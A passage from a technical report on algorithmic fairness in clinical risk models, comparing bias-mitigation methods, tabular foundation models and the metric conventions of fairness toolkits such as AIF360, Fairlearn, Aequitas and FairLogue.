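The second output learns to predict the attribute, but training reverses its error signal before that signal reaches the shared layers. Those layers therefore learn to make the attribute harder to predict while keeping what helps to predict the outcome. A larger λ strengthens this effect. In one test, a separate model predicted the attribute with an AUC of 0.783 from the raw features, but only 0.542 from FairTFM's internal representation at λ = 25.

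The table gives averages over 120 tasks built from US census data, with sex, age or race as the protected attribute.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC | Statistical parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.728 | 0.733 | 0.107 | 0.094 | 0.134 |
| XGBoost | 0.744 | 0.760 | 0.116 | 0.097 | 0.144 |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.121 | 0.098 | 0.145 |
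| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.077 | 0.065 | 0.098 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 0.688 | 0.731 | 0.059 | 0.025 | 0.072 |

At λ = 0.7, FairTFM's equalized odds difference is about a third smaller than TabPFN's. Its accuracy is 4.1 percentage points below TabPFN's, 1.5 below XGBoost's and about equal to logistic regression's. At λ = 25, its equalized odds difference is half of TabPFN's, and its accuracy is 8.2 points below TabPFN's, 5.6 below XGBoost's and 4.0 below logistic regression's.

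Much of the accuracy loss at λ = 0.7 probably comes from FairTFM's small network rather than its fairness components. When the researchers trained the same network without those components, it reached a similar accuracy with larger gaps. At λ = 25, part of the smaller gap could come from flagging fewer people, but the results do not include the share flagged.

The first three rows are the most relevant to model class. The paper describes the unconstrained foundation models as the least fair, but TabPFN's equalized odds difference is only 0.001 above XGBoost's and 0.011 above logistic regression's. TabPFN was 4 points more accurate than logistic regression and had almost the same average disparities, as the data-first view would predict. However, averages of absolute gaps can hide disagreement, because two models with the same average could have gaps in opposite directions on the same task.

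### How much of this evidence is clinical

Very little of the fairness evidence on tabular foundation models comes from patients. In the study by Liu and colleagues, only the heart data are clinical. The 2025 study of context changes used no hospital records. The FairTFM paper adds 12 tasks to its 120 census tasks. Two of the 12 concern readmission to US hospitals, by sex and by race, but the paper reports only averages over all 12.

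Clinical use is ahead of these audits. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the developers' report on that version, lists applications including breast cancer treatment, stroke diagnosis and antibiotic dosing. Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues (2026), in *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, compared TabPFN v2.5 with twelve conventional models on twelve clinical tasks. TabPFN had a higher AUC than the best conventional model on two tasks and a lower one on ten, mostly by less than 0.02. Picking the best of twelve conventional models for each task favours those models, so the two approaches are probably about equal.

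The two approaches could still differ in their disparities, because they may rely on partly different information. When Shaktah and colleagues examined predictions of cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein builds up in the heart, TabPFN typically shared 7 to 10 of its 20 most important features with each conventional model.

Clinical evidence is better for calibration than for fairness, but it covers whole cohorts rather than subgroups. In *Systematic evaluation of machine learning models for clinical risk prediction*, TabPFN had a mean squared error of 0.124 on one hospital dataset, against 0.134 for both logistic regression and CatBoost. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks and compared three newer foundation models with a penalized logistic regression. Each foundation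 model's calibration slope was about as close to 1 as the regression's in 36 or 37 of 48 scenarios. The foundation models were clearly better in only four scenarios, all with 200 patients and a 3% event rate.

The foundation models also differed from one another. At a 10% event rate, TabICLv2's predictions were too extreme with 200 patients (median calibration slopes of 0.83 to 0.85), while TabPFN-3.5's tended to be too moderate with 200 and 500 patients (1.02 to 1.19). The deep network for blood clots also had slopes well below 1. Neural models therefore do not share a typical direction of miscalibration.

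Much of TabICLv2's calibration problem comes from one default setting, the softmax temperature. The software divides every prediction's log-odds by 0.9, which would turn a correct risk of 3% into 2.1% and one of 20% into 17.6%. An audit would then find risk underestimated by about 30% in a low-risk group and about 12% in a high-risk group, although the setting alone caused the difference. With 3,000 patients and a 10% event rate, changing the setting to 1.0 raised the share of samples with acceptable calibration from 8–13% to 62–71%.

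On real clinical data, none of the models stayed calibrated when the event rate differed between the development and test populations. In a sepsis dataset, the rate was 4.9% in one population and 19% in the other, and every model badly misestimated average risk. Recalibrating on 500 local patients removed most of the error. The same problem could arise within a hospital if a group's event rate changes after the hospital assembles its context, and pretraining does not protect against it.

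## Do bias corrections that work for one model class work for another?

Recalibration worked for every model in the sepsis data. Corrections for unequal error rates, known as bias mitigation, have worked less consistently. They can change the training data, the training procedure or the trained model's predictions, and each type has different requirements for the classifier.

### Reweighing the training data

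Kamiran and Calders, in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2012), proposed giving each training record a weight that depends on its group a and outcome y:

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

The numerator is how common the combination would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. The weights below come from the opioid study's counts for premature discontinuation.

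| | Episodes | Weight | Weighted episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, discontinued | 34,779 | 0.900 | 31,304 |
| Black, did not | 23,035 | 1.151 | 26,510 |
| White, discontinued | 163,842 | 1.021 | 167,317 |
| White, did not | 145,169 | 0.976 | 141,694 |

Reweighing changes the weighted discontinuation rate to 54.1% in both groups, from 60% for Black patients and 53% for White patients. A model that fits the weighted data well multiplies each Black patient's odds of discontinuation by 0.900/1.151 = 0.78 and each White patient's by 1.05. A score of 50% then corresponds to a true risk of 56% for a Black patient and 49% for a White patient. Reweighing therefore acts much like setting a separate threshold for each group, but it does so by changing the scores, which are then no longer calibrated within each group.

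Reweighing works with any learner that accepts weights, and standard software for all three model classes does. For learners that don't, Kamiran and Calders suggest resampling the records in proportion to their weights. The model classes may still respond differently, because a logistic regression with race as an input can adjust to the weights through a single coefficient, whereas a forest has to adjust across thousands of splits.

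### Exponentiated gradient reduction

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) builds the correction into training. The algorithm trains a model, measures its fairness violations, raises the penalty for the errors that cause them, and retrains.

In the first worked example, each group has 1,000 patients and group B has the higher FPR. If the algorithm adds a penalty of λ times the FPR gap to the overall error rate, with λ = 0.1, a false alarm counts as 1 + 0.1 × 2,000/900 = 1.22 ordinary errors in group B and 1 − 0.1 × 2,000/800 = 0.75 in group A. If λ exceeds 0.4, the weight in group A becomes negative, and the next model trains on group A's healthy patients as if they were sick. The penalties grow exponentially with the accumulated violation, which gives the method its name. Training stops when neither a new model nor new penalties would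 improve the solution by more than a set tolerance.

The method produces a collection of models, and the software picks one at random for each prediction, so the same patient could be flagged one day but not the next. The method doesn't require a new patient's group unless the model uses it as an input. It can enforce statistical parity or equalized odds, but Agarwal and colleagues show that it cannot enforce calibration or equal PPV, because those conditions depend on the prediction.

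The learning algorithm must support example weights, and retraining the model repeatedly must be practical. The guarantee also assumes that each round of training produces the best model for the current costs, which ordinary training of forests and networks only approximates.

### Group-specific thresholds

Threshold correction does not change the model. The analyst plots each group's ROC curve, which shows the TPR available at every FPR, and picks a cutoff for each group. For equal opportunity, Hardt and colleagues need only one fixed cutoff per group. Equalized odds is harder because both groups must have the same TPR and FPR, and their curves may not cross at a useful point. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) describes the usual solution, which gives each group two cutoffs and flags patients between them at random with a fixed probability. Each group can then reach any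 point between its curve and the diagonal.

The method uses scores that rank patients, and it requires the group membership of every new patient. It can also work with only yes-or-no flags, but it then causes more errors. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) describes a version that reverses flags at random, with probabilities chosen for each group. In the first worked example, this version would randomly remove one in seven of group A's flags and add flags to one in fourteen of its unflagged patients. Group A would then have the same TPR (0.70) and FPR (0.15) as group B. Its missed cases would rise from 40 to 60 and its false alarms from 80 to 120, and nobody in group B would benefit.

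If a classifier produces scores, the analyst can correct bias with less loss of accuracy by changing the least certain decisions first. Kamiran and Calders found that this preserved considerably more accuracy than random changes for a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a naive Bayes classifier. But the group with the worse ROC curve still limits the performance possible under equalized odds.

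### Three corrections on the opioid data

*Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* applied all three methods, using the toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360. The table gives the percentage FPR for premature discontinuation, first for White patients and then for Black patients. The network's figure of 47.3 was calculated from the reported gap.

| Correction | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
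|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5 / 65.1 | 28.4 / 53.7 | 30.1 / 56.9 | 28.8 / 57.1 |
| Reweighing | 40.7 / 42.1 | 31.8 / 36.3 | 33.7 / 36.9 | 35.6 / 39.0 |
| Exponentiated gradient | 49.5 / 50.6 | 49.4 / 51.6 | 49.9 / 54.2 | not run |
| Group thresholds | 57.2 / 57.5 | 36.5 / 39.6 | 37.1 / 38.4 | 47.3 / 67.2 |

Group thresholds cut the average gap to 0.6 points for logistic regression, 3.1 for the random forest and 1.4 for boosted trees, but left a gap of 19.9 points for the neural network. Reweighing was more consistent, leaving gaps of 1.4 to 4.5 points across all four models.

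The gaps closed partly because every correction raised the FPR for White patients in every model. Under thresholding, the network's FPR also rose for Black patients, from 57% to 67%. Flagging more patients has a benefit, because the model misses fewer of those who drop out. Thresholding raised logistic regression's TPR for White patients from 57% to 75%, but lowered it for Black patients from 82% to 75%.

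Equalizing error rates also widened the PPV gap between White and Black patients, which had been small in the uncorrected models. After thresholding, the reported rates imply a PPV of 60% for White patients and 66% for Black patients under logistic regression, and gaps of 4 to 5 points for the two tree ensembles. By Chouldechova's equation, any successful correction of this kind has a similar effect in every model class.

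For retention beyond 180 days, the study's appendix gives these equalized odds differences.

| Attribute and correction | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, none | 0.208 | 0.226 | 0.235 | 0.212 |
| Race, reweighing | 0.015 | 0.099 | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Race, exponentiated gradient | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.008 | not run |
| Race, thresholds | 0.006 | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.226 |
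| Age, none | 0.562 | 0.428 | 0.450 | 0.484 |
| Age, reweighing | 0.022 | 0.050 | 0.045 | 0.061 |
| Age, exponentiated gradient | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.027 | not run |
| Age, thresholds | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.453 |

Reweighing helped every class, but it helped logistic regression most, which is consistent with the single-coefficient argument. Of the four models, only the reweighed logistic regression would pass a cutoff of 0.05 on the racial gap. Thresholding failed again for the network, whose racial gap in FPR was 14.9 points afterwards, no smaller than before.

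Exponentiated gradient was less dependable than these retention results suggest. For discontinuation, it reduced the age gap from 0.173 to only 0.104 in the random forest, compared with 0.144 to 0.018 in logistic regression. Overfitting may explain the forest's result, since a flexible model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training patients and still violate it on new ones. But it can explain at most part of the result, because the same kind of forest did well for retention.

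The corrections changed how many patients the models flagged, which complicates the comparison. For retention, race-specific thresholds increased the proportion of episodes flagged by logistic regression from 19% to 47%. Age-specific thresholds lowered its accuracy from 64.3% to 57.1%, below the 61.4% that a model flagging nobody would have scored.

### Why thresholding failed for the network

The study suggests that the network's scores were close to 0 or 1, so adjusting the thresholds could do little to change error rates. It does not report the distribution of scores, and its other results are evidence against this explanation.

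Polarized scores still rank patients, so if most scores lie above 0.99, the analyst can set a cutoff at 0.995. Polarization would matter if the software rounded scores until many patients tied, or if it tried only cutoffs near 0.5. A randomized correction could still work even with ties. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) notes that randomized thresholds reach every point in the convex hull of a group's ROC points, and the worked example above equalized the odds with flags alone. The polarization explanation would suit a different method, reject-option classification, which changes only decisions with scores near 0.5.

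The network's scores were probably not polarized. Across ten training runs, its AUC had a standard deviation of only 0.003, but the standard deviation of its FPR was about 7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 to 1 point for the forest. The runs ranked patients about equally well, but small shifts in the overall level of the scores moved many patients across the cutoff, which suggests that many scores were near 0.5.

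Poor calibration doesn't explain the failure either, for a similar reason. Stretching or shifting all of a group's scores leaves their order unchanged, so the ROC curve stays the same and a suitable cutoff still exists. Weak ranking doesn't explain it because thresholding worked for logistic regression, which had lower AUCs than the network (0.657 against 0.665 for White patients, and 0.629 against 0.641 for Black patients). If the network's scores are roughly normal, cutoffs that give both groups an FPR of 40% would produce TPRs of about 64% for White patients and 60% for Black patients, a gap of under 4 points even without randomization.

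Another possible explanation, that thresholds chosen on validation data did not transfer to the test data, seems unlikely. The validation set had about 51,000 episodes, including some 3,200 Black patients who did not drop out, so sampling error in their false positive rate would be about one percentage point. Such errors would also favour Black patients in some runs and White patients in others, whereas the network's equalized odds difference after thresholding averaged 0.201 with a standard deviation of only 0.022. Applying cutoffs set on one trained network to another would shift both groups' rates in the same direction, so it would not readily create a gap of 20 percentage points either.

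The overall rates suggest a problem in how the software applied the correction. For retention, race-specific thresholds raised the overall FPR from 13–14% to 37–41% in the other three models, but only from about 15% to 16% in the network. For discontinuation, the network's overall FPR rose to 50% whether the thresholds were set by race, ethnicity or age. A single cutoff for everyone would produce that pattern, but it would not explain the size of the racial gap, which should have been about 28 points rather than 20 if a single cutoff had been lowered that far.

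The researchers could settle the question by plotting each group's ROC curve from saved predictions and reapplying the thresholds to them, which requires no retraining. Until they do, the result is weak evidence that group thresholds don't suit neural networks.

The missing exponentiated gradient results for the neural network need similar caution. The study says the method is incompatible with the network because neural networks are non-convex and typically don't support stable weighting of individual records. But forests aren't convex either, and the study reweighed individual records for the same network with good results. Agarwal and colleagues also list neural networks among the classifiers that exponentiated gradient covers.

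Model size is a more practical obstacle. *FIFA* (2022) notes that exponentiated gradient must keep every intermediate model, which is less feasible for very large networks. The opioid study's network was tiny, so storing dozens of copies would have been easy. For larger networks, *FIFA* notes that a grid search over penalties avoids the problem by returning a single model. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes AIF360's version of that search as compatible with any learner that produces yes-or-no predictions.

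### Multicalibration for emergency admissions

Correcting calibration separately for each sex and each racial group can miss errors for combinations of the two. Suppose a model predicts a 25% risk of admission for everyone in four groups of equal size. White men and Black women have an admission rate of 30%, and White women and Black men have a rate of 20%. The model is then perfectly calibrated for men, women, White patients and Black patients, but its prediction is off by 5 percentage points for each of the four groups.

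Multicalibration searches for such errors directly. The algorithm bins each group's patients by predicted risk, as for ECE. If a bin's mean prediction differs from its event rate by more than a tolerance α, the algorithm shifts those patients' predictions towards the event rate. It repeats the search because correcting women's scores can worsen calibration for Black patients, and it stops when no sufficiently large bin has a gap above α. Like threshold correction, multicalibration requires only scores, outcomes and group membership, so it can be applied to any model class.

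In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025) tested it on 160,016 adult visits from MIMIC-IV and 22,222 visits to Boston Children's Hospital. They set α at 0.01 and ignored bins with less than 0.1% of the sample. They also tested a second method, which instead changed the training to favor high balanced accuracy (the mean of TPR and one minus FPR) and a low false negative rate in the worst-off group. Each correction treated race, ethnicity and gender either separately or in combination. The table gives averages over the combined groups for the tree ensemble, from 100 random splits of the data.

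| | No correction | Attributes separately | Attributes combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, MIMIC-IV | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.065 |
| ECE, Boston Children's | 0.111 | 0.086 | 0.080 |
| False negative rate, MIMIC-IV | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.125 |
| False negative rate, Boston Children's | 0.108 | not given | 0.102 |

The corrections reduced overall performance only slightly. AUC stayed within 0.01 of the uncorrected models' AUC. The largest reported loss was at Boston Children's, where the false-negative correction lowered the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.67 to 0.64.

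The benefits for the smallest groups are less certain. In MIMIC-IV, ECE for American Indian and Alaska Native men fell from 0.119 when the correction treated the attributes separately to 0.097 when it used the combined groups. These men made about 0.1% of visits, or roughly 80 visits in each test set. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.1 by chance alone in a group that small.

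Lett and colleagues describe the results for penalized logistic regression as largely consistent and give them only in supplementary figures. The direction of the benefit therefore seems to be the same in a linear model as in trees, but the article gives no numbers for comparing its size. It also calls the tree model XGBoost in one place and a random forest in another. Lett and colleagues did not test a neural network.

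## How AIF360 and other toolkits compute fairness from the same predictions

The corrections in the opioid study came from Fairlearn and AIF360, and auditors often use the same packages to measure disparities. Each package has built-in choices that an auditor might not notice, such as which group is the reference and whether a gap is signed or absolute, so two teams can reach opposite conclusions from the same predictions.

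### Inputs and defaults

The auditor gives AIF360 the true and predicted labels and names a privileged and an unprivileged group. Every difference is the unprivileged group's rate minus the privileged group's. Fairlearn takes the outcomes, the predictions and a column of group labels. It has no reference group and subtracts the lowest group's rate from the highest, so its differences are never negative. Aequitas, another open-source toolkit, takes one table of scores, outcomes and group labels, and divides each group's rate by a reference group's.

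| | AIF360 | Fairlearn | Aequitas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference group | Auditor names it | None | Largest group, group with the lowest value, or auditor's choice |
| Main comparison | Signed difference | Highest minus lowest | Ratio to the reference |
| More than two groups | Pooled into two | All, but only the extremes count | Each against the reference |
| Uncertainty | None built in | Bootstrap intervals | Significance tests at the 5% level |
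| Latest release | 0.6.1, April 2024 | 0.14.0, June 2026 | 1.0.0, January 2024 |

With more than two groups, these conventions produce different numbers. In the tutorial *Group Fairness Metrics*, a model selects 22.6% of male applicants, 14.9% of female applicants and 10.8% of non-binary applicants. Fairlearn gives a difference of 0.12 and a ratio of 0.48. An AIF360 user who compares women with men gets −0.08 and 0.66. Adding non-binary applicants to the unprivileged group would give a difference between −0.08 and −0.12, depending on how many there are. If the cutoff is an absolute difference of 0.1, the same predictions fail with Fairlearn but pass when the AIF360 user compares only women with men.

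AIF360 also requires the auditor to say which label is "favourable", and it counts a true positive when both the outcome and the prediction are favourable. This suits loans better than medicine, because the favourable outcome in a model of death or disease is staying well, but the audit usually concerns the patients who fall ill. In this report's first worked example, the equal opportunity difference was −0.10 with illness as the positive label. If the auditor makes health the favourable label, AIF360 compares the shares of healthy patients left unflagged, 0.85 and 0.90, and the difference is −0.05.

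The sign can also flip by accident. In AIF360's scikit-learn-style interface, the average odds difference function treats the group coded 1 as privileged by default. If a hospital codes women as 1 and men as 0 and keeps this default, a disadvantage for women appears with the sign that normally marks a disadvantage for men.

Two Aequitas metrics have names that are easy to confuse. "Predicted prevalence" is the share of a group that the model flags. "Predicted positive rate" is the group's share of everyone flagged, so it depends on group size. If a model flags 45% of 1,000 patients in one group and 45% of 4,000 in another, the ratio of predicted prevalences is 1, but the ratio of predicted positive rates is 0.25.

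Of the three toolkits, only Aequitas helps set the threshold. Its programming interface can flag patients above a given score, a fixed number of top-ranked patients, or a fixed percentage of them. The last two options let an auditor compare a logistic regression with boosted trees when both flag the same number of patients. Users of the other two toolkits normally apply a threshold before the audit. Many modelling packages use 0.5 by default, which may flag very few patients when the outcome is uncommon.

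### Corrections and upkeep

AIF360 has the broadest set of corrections. Lale, a library that wraps them, includes reweighing, a disparate impact remover, a prejudice remover, equalized odds post-processing and reject-option classification. Fairlearn offers exponentiated gradient, group thresholds, correlation removal and adversarial training. Fairlearn 0.13 added a method that learns a new representation of the data.

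Aequitas added corrections in version 1.0, which *Aequitas Flow* (Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues) describes as a pipeline for training, tuning and evaluating models. One correction, FairGBM, is a constrained version of the LightGBM boosting package, so an analyst cannot apply it to a logistic regression or a neural network. Another sets a threshold for each group while holding an overall rate fixed, so an analyst can, for example, equalize false positive rates while still flagging 10% of patients. This second method would have made the opioid results easier to interpret.

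Only Fairlearn is visibly under active development. According to piwheels' *fairlearn* page, version 0.14.0 came out on 7 June 2026, less than eight months after 0.13.0, and Fairlearn's *Installation and version guide* already has an entry for 0.15.0. AIF360's last release was on 8 April 2024, according to piwheels' *aif360* page, and the package page for AI Fairness 360 lists nothing newer. Safety CLI's *Aequitas* page dates version 1.0.0 to 30 January 2024. The formulas in older releases still work, but errors in their documentation can go uncorrected for years.

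### One model, opposite verdicts

Suppose a model scores two groups of 1,000 patients, and half of each group has the disease. In group U, the unprivileged group, the model finds 300 of the 500 sick patients and raises 150 false alarms. In group P, it finds 400 and raises 50. Group U therefore has a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.3, compared with 0.8 and 0.1 in group P. The model is worse for group U on both rates, but it flags 450 patients in each group.

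The verdicts below use ±0.1 for differences and 0.8 to 1.25 for ratios. The Aequitas ratios use group P as the reference.

| Toolkit | Measure | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Statistical parity difference | 0 | pass |
| AIF360 | Disparate impact | 1 | pass |
| AIF360 | Average odds difference | 0 | pass |
| AIF360 | Average predictive value difference | −0.02 | pass |
| AIF360 | Equal opportunity difference | −0.20 | fail |
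| AIF360 | Average absolute odds difference | 0.20 | fail |
| AIF360 and Fairlearn | Equalized odds difference | 0.20 | fail |
| Fairlearn | Demographic parity difference | 0 | pass |
| Aequitas | Predicted prevalence ratio | 1 | pass |
| Aequitas | FPR ratio | 3.0 | fail |
| Aequitas | False negative rate ratio | 2.0 | fail |

A team would call this model perfectly fair if it reported AIF360's average odds difference, but would reject it if it reported Fairlearn's equalized odds difference. AIF360 includes both measures, so a team could reach either conclusion using AIF360 alone.

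The average odds difference is zero because of the base rate. The share of a group that a model flags is

share flagged = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

where p is the base rate. When p is 0.5, this is simply the mean of TPR and FPR. If both groups have that base rate, the average odds difference therefore equals the statistical parity difference exactly and contains no extra information about errors. At other base rates the two measures differ, but opposite gaps in TPR and FPR still cancel.

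AIF360's documentation says that an average odds difference of 0 indicates equality of odds. Equal odds do always give 0, but unequal odds can give 0 too. The average predictive value difference has the same weakness. Here the PPV gap is −0.22 and the gap in the false omission rate, the share of unflagged patients who have the disease, is +0.18. Both gaps are bad for group U, but their average is close to zero because they have opposite signs.

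The first problem was reported on AIF360's *Issues* list on 23 April 2024, in a complaint that the average odds difference is wrongly presented as a relaxation of equalized odds. The latest release came out 15 days earlier, so no release has addressed the complaint. AIF360 provides a safe alternative, the average odds error, which takes the absolute value of each gap before averaging.

Fairlearn's developers considered adding the average to their package. In the discussion titled *ENH added agg argument to equalized odds difference and ratio to support*, one developer was surprised that AIF360 let the gaps cancel, and another participant advised computing the error rates separately. The developers settled on an optional setting that averages the two unsigned gaps. In the example, this setting gives 0.20, the same as the default.

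Fidelity's Jurity library uses the name "average odds" for a third quantity:

½ [(FPR₁ − FPR₂) + (TPR₂ − TPR₁)]

Jurity subtracts the groups in the opposite order for the second gap. With group U as group 1, the result is 0.20 instead of AIF360's zero. Rearranging the terms shows that Jurity's version is the difference between the groups' balanced accuracies, which are 0.85 for group P and 0.65 for group U. It detects a model that performs worse in one group, but it can miss a model that flags one group more often.

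The opioid data show how much this matters in practice. For premature discontinuation, the racial gaps in FPR and TPR had the same sign in all four models, and the two formulas turn them into these results:

| | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average odds, AIF360's formula | 0.273 | 0.237 | 0.249 | 0.265 |
| Average odds, Jurity's formula | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.019 | 0.019 |

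Every model in the four classes fails by a wide margin under one formula and passes easily under the other, so the choice of formula matters far more here than the choice of model class.

### How two model classes can seem to agree or disagree

In other data, the formula can create or hide a difference between model classes. The figures below are invented. The logistic regression is the one from the example above, and the base rate is still 0.5 in both groups.

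| | Logistic regression | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group U: TPR, FPR | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.68, 0.08 | 0.80, 0.10 |
| Group P: TPR, FPR | 0.80, 0.10 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.30 |
| Average odds difference (AIF360) | 0 | −0.12 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity difference (AIF360) | −0.20 | −0.12 | +0.20 |
| Equalized odds difference (Fairlearn) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| FPR ratio, U ÷ P (Aequitas) | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

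Only the logistic regression is fair under the average odds difference. Both it and the boosted trees fail under the equalized odds difference, but the trees have the smaller gap. An auditor could therefore conclude that moving from a linear model to trees increased or reduced the disparity, depending on the metric.

The logistic regression and the neural network disadvantage opposite groups but have the same equalized odds difference, so a Fairlearn user could report from that number alone that the disparity holds across both model classes. The sign of the equal opportunity difference shows the reversal. An auditor can also see it by printing the rates for each group, which Fairlearn stores.

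Ratios can exaggerate the gap between groups when a model flags few people, as in the New York mortgage data. If one model has false positive rates of 3% and 1% in the two groups, and another has 32% and 30%, the difference is 0.02 for both. Aequitas would report ratios of 3.0 and 1.07, and only the second model would pass with a tolerance of 0.8 to 1.25.

The choice of reference group can vary with the model too. Aequitas has an option that uses the group with the lowest value of each measure as the reference. In the opioid data, the age group with the lowest FPR varied by model, so this option would compare FPRs against different age groups for different model classes. An auditor who compares model classes should fix the reference group in advance and report each group's TPR and FPR, so that readers can calculate any measure of equal error rates.

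### Calibration, uncertainty and intersecting groups

None of the three toolkits has a standard function for computing a calibration slope or curve for each subgroup. AIF360 computes the "generalized" error rates from the proof by Pleiss and colleagues, but these do not test calibration, because even a well-calibrated model will generally have different rates across subgroups when their base rates differ.

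Fairlearn is the easiest to extend, because its user guide includes a chapter on defining custom metrics. An analyst can write a function that subtracts the event rate from the mean predicted risk, pass in risk scores instead of flags, and get the result for each group. The per-group values matter more than the difference between them, because a model that overestimates risk by five percentage points in both groups has a difference of zero but is miscalibrated for everyone. Aequitas offers only a coarse check, the share of flagged patients in each group who have the outcome.

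AIF360's classification metrics return single numbers without uncertainty intervals. Fairlearn can bootstrap its results, but chance inflates its difference between the highest and lowest group values, as it did in the multiverse study by Simson and colleagues. A bootstrap interval for that difference can't extend below zero, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence of a disparity. Intervals for each group, or for a signed difference between two named groups, avoid this problem.

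Aequitas tests each disparity for significance at the 5% level. With five groups, auditing its six default measures involves 24 comparisons with the reference group. If no true gaps existed, about one comparison would still be significant on average. None of the three packages provides a paired test of two models' gaps, so the analyst has to run one separately.

For intersecting groups, Fairlearn compares every combination of the attributes it receives. Given race and sex, it calculates rates for Black women, White men and so on. AIF360 lets the auditor define a group by several attributes at once. It also measures differential fairness, which is based on the largest ratio between outcomes in any two intersecting groups, and searches for badly served subgroups defined by linear combinations of attributes. Aequitas builds its groups from one attribute at a time, so the auditor must first create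 a combined column with values such as "Black female".

### Tools built for hospitals

Several packages are meant to fill these gaps for clinical users. An early one, FairMLHealth, has a tutorial that grew out of a 2020 conference session. The tutorial's example uses 4,818 admissions of patients aged 65 and over from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV. The model predicts which patients will stay in intensive care longer than average, so that a hypothetical programme can offer them health and financial counselling.

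The tutorial compares this baseline with three alternatives: a model without the protected attribute, a model trained with a fairness constraint, and a model from a different standard algorithm. An analyst who follows it will therefore check at least once whether a disparity persists when the algorithm changes. But FairMLHealth imports measures from AIF360, and parts of the tutorial require Fairlearn, so the tutorial inherits conventions from both toolkits. The example data also have 41 ethnicity categories, averaging about 118 admissions each. The analyst has to decide how to merge them, and that decision can change the result.

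Souligne and Subbian (2026) argue in *FairLogue* that existing toolkits mostly compare groups on a single attribute and do not natively handle several at once. This is more accurate about common practice than about the software, since both Fairlearn and AIF360 can compare groups defined by several attributes. FairLogue automates the comparison of these intersecting groups. Its first component trains a model, such as logistic regression, a random forest or a neural network, and reports the gaps by each attribute and by their combinations.

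The second component accounts for treatment. Suppose a model flags a patient as high-risk, a doctor treats the patient, and the illness never develops. An ordinary audit counts this as a false positive, although the flag may have been right. FairLogue instead estimates error rates for the outcome that patients would have had without treatment. The third component extends this approach to settings with no specific treatment. It shuffles the group labels many times and checks whether the real gaps exceed those in the shuffled data. The result is a "u-value". Unlike a small p-value, a small u-value means that the gaps are consistent with chance.

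Souligne and Subbian tested FairLogue on 3,880 All of Us participants with glaucoma, 726 of whom had surgery within six months of diagnosis. A logistic regression with 56 predictors had an AUC of 0.709.

| | Black | White | All races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women tested | 170 | 238 | 433 |
| Men tested | 130 | 247 | 402 |
| TPR, women | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| TPR, men | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| TPR, both | 0.69 | 0.61 | not given |
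| FPR, women | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| FPR, men | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| FPR, both | 0.40 | 0.30 | not given |

The TPR gap is 0.08 by race, 0.17 by gender and 0.33 across the four combined groups. Souligne and Subbian conclude that audits of single attributes can mask larger inequities. However, the combined gap could not have been smaller than either single-attribute gap, because each single-attribute TPR is a weighted average of combined-group TPRs. The TPR for women, for example, averages those for Black and White women.

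Small group sizes widen the gap further. At the cohort's surgery rate of 18.7%, the four combined groups would have about 24 to 46 surgical patients each. If the groups' true TPRs were equal, the gap due to chance would average about 0.17 and exceed 0.29 about one time in twenty. The observed gap of 0.33 is therefore probably not all due to chance, but the size of the true gap is very uncertain.

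The direction of the gaps is more informative than the maximum. Among men, the share of surgical patients the model identified was 27 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients, but among women it was 12 points lower. These gaps partly cancel when men and women are combined, so an audit by race alone shows a gap of only 8 points and cannot reveal the reversal.

The study describes its test set as a 20% holdout, which would be 776 of the 3,880 participants, but the women and men tested add up to 835. The 3,880 is the count before the researchers upsampled, or duplicated, minority cases. They apparently did this before splitting the data, in which case copies of the same patient could be in both the training and test sets.

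FairLogue's third component produced a very different result from the first. Its u-values were close to zero, so the gaps looked no larger than chance after adjusting for the patients' other characteristics. Souligne and Subbian warn against reading this as proof of fairness, because u-values also fall towards zero when group membership is only weakly related to the outcome. A user could still quote either the gap of 0.33 or the near-zero u-values from the same run. The example covers only a logistic regression, so it doesn't show whether another model class would reverse the racial gap between men and women in the same way.

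FairCareAI (version 0.3.0, July 2026) is the most complete of the clinical tools. It takes predicted risks and outcomes from any model and produces subgroup error rates, calibration curves and bootstrap intervals, and it can also analyse intersecting groups. By default it compares patients with those who are White, male, commercially insured, English-speaking and not disabled. It flags gaps above 0.1 in the true or false positive rate and calibration errors above 0.05.

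FairCareAI will not run until the user has written a justification for the chosen fairness measure. It suggests equalized odds for models that trigger an intervention and demographic parity for models that allocate limited resources. These categories overlap, since the documentation lists referral to care management under the first and the assignment of care-coordination slots under the second. In the worked example, the model would fail under equalized odds as a referral tool but pass under demographic parity as a way of assigning slots.

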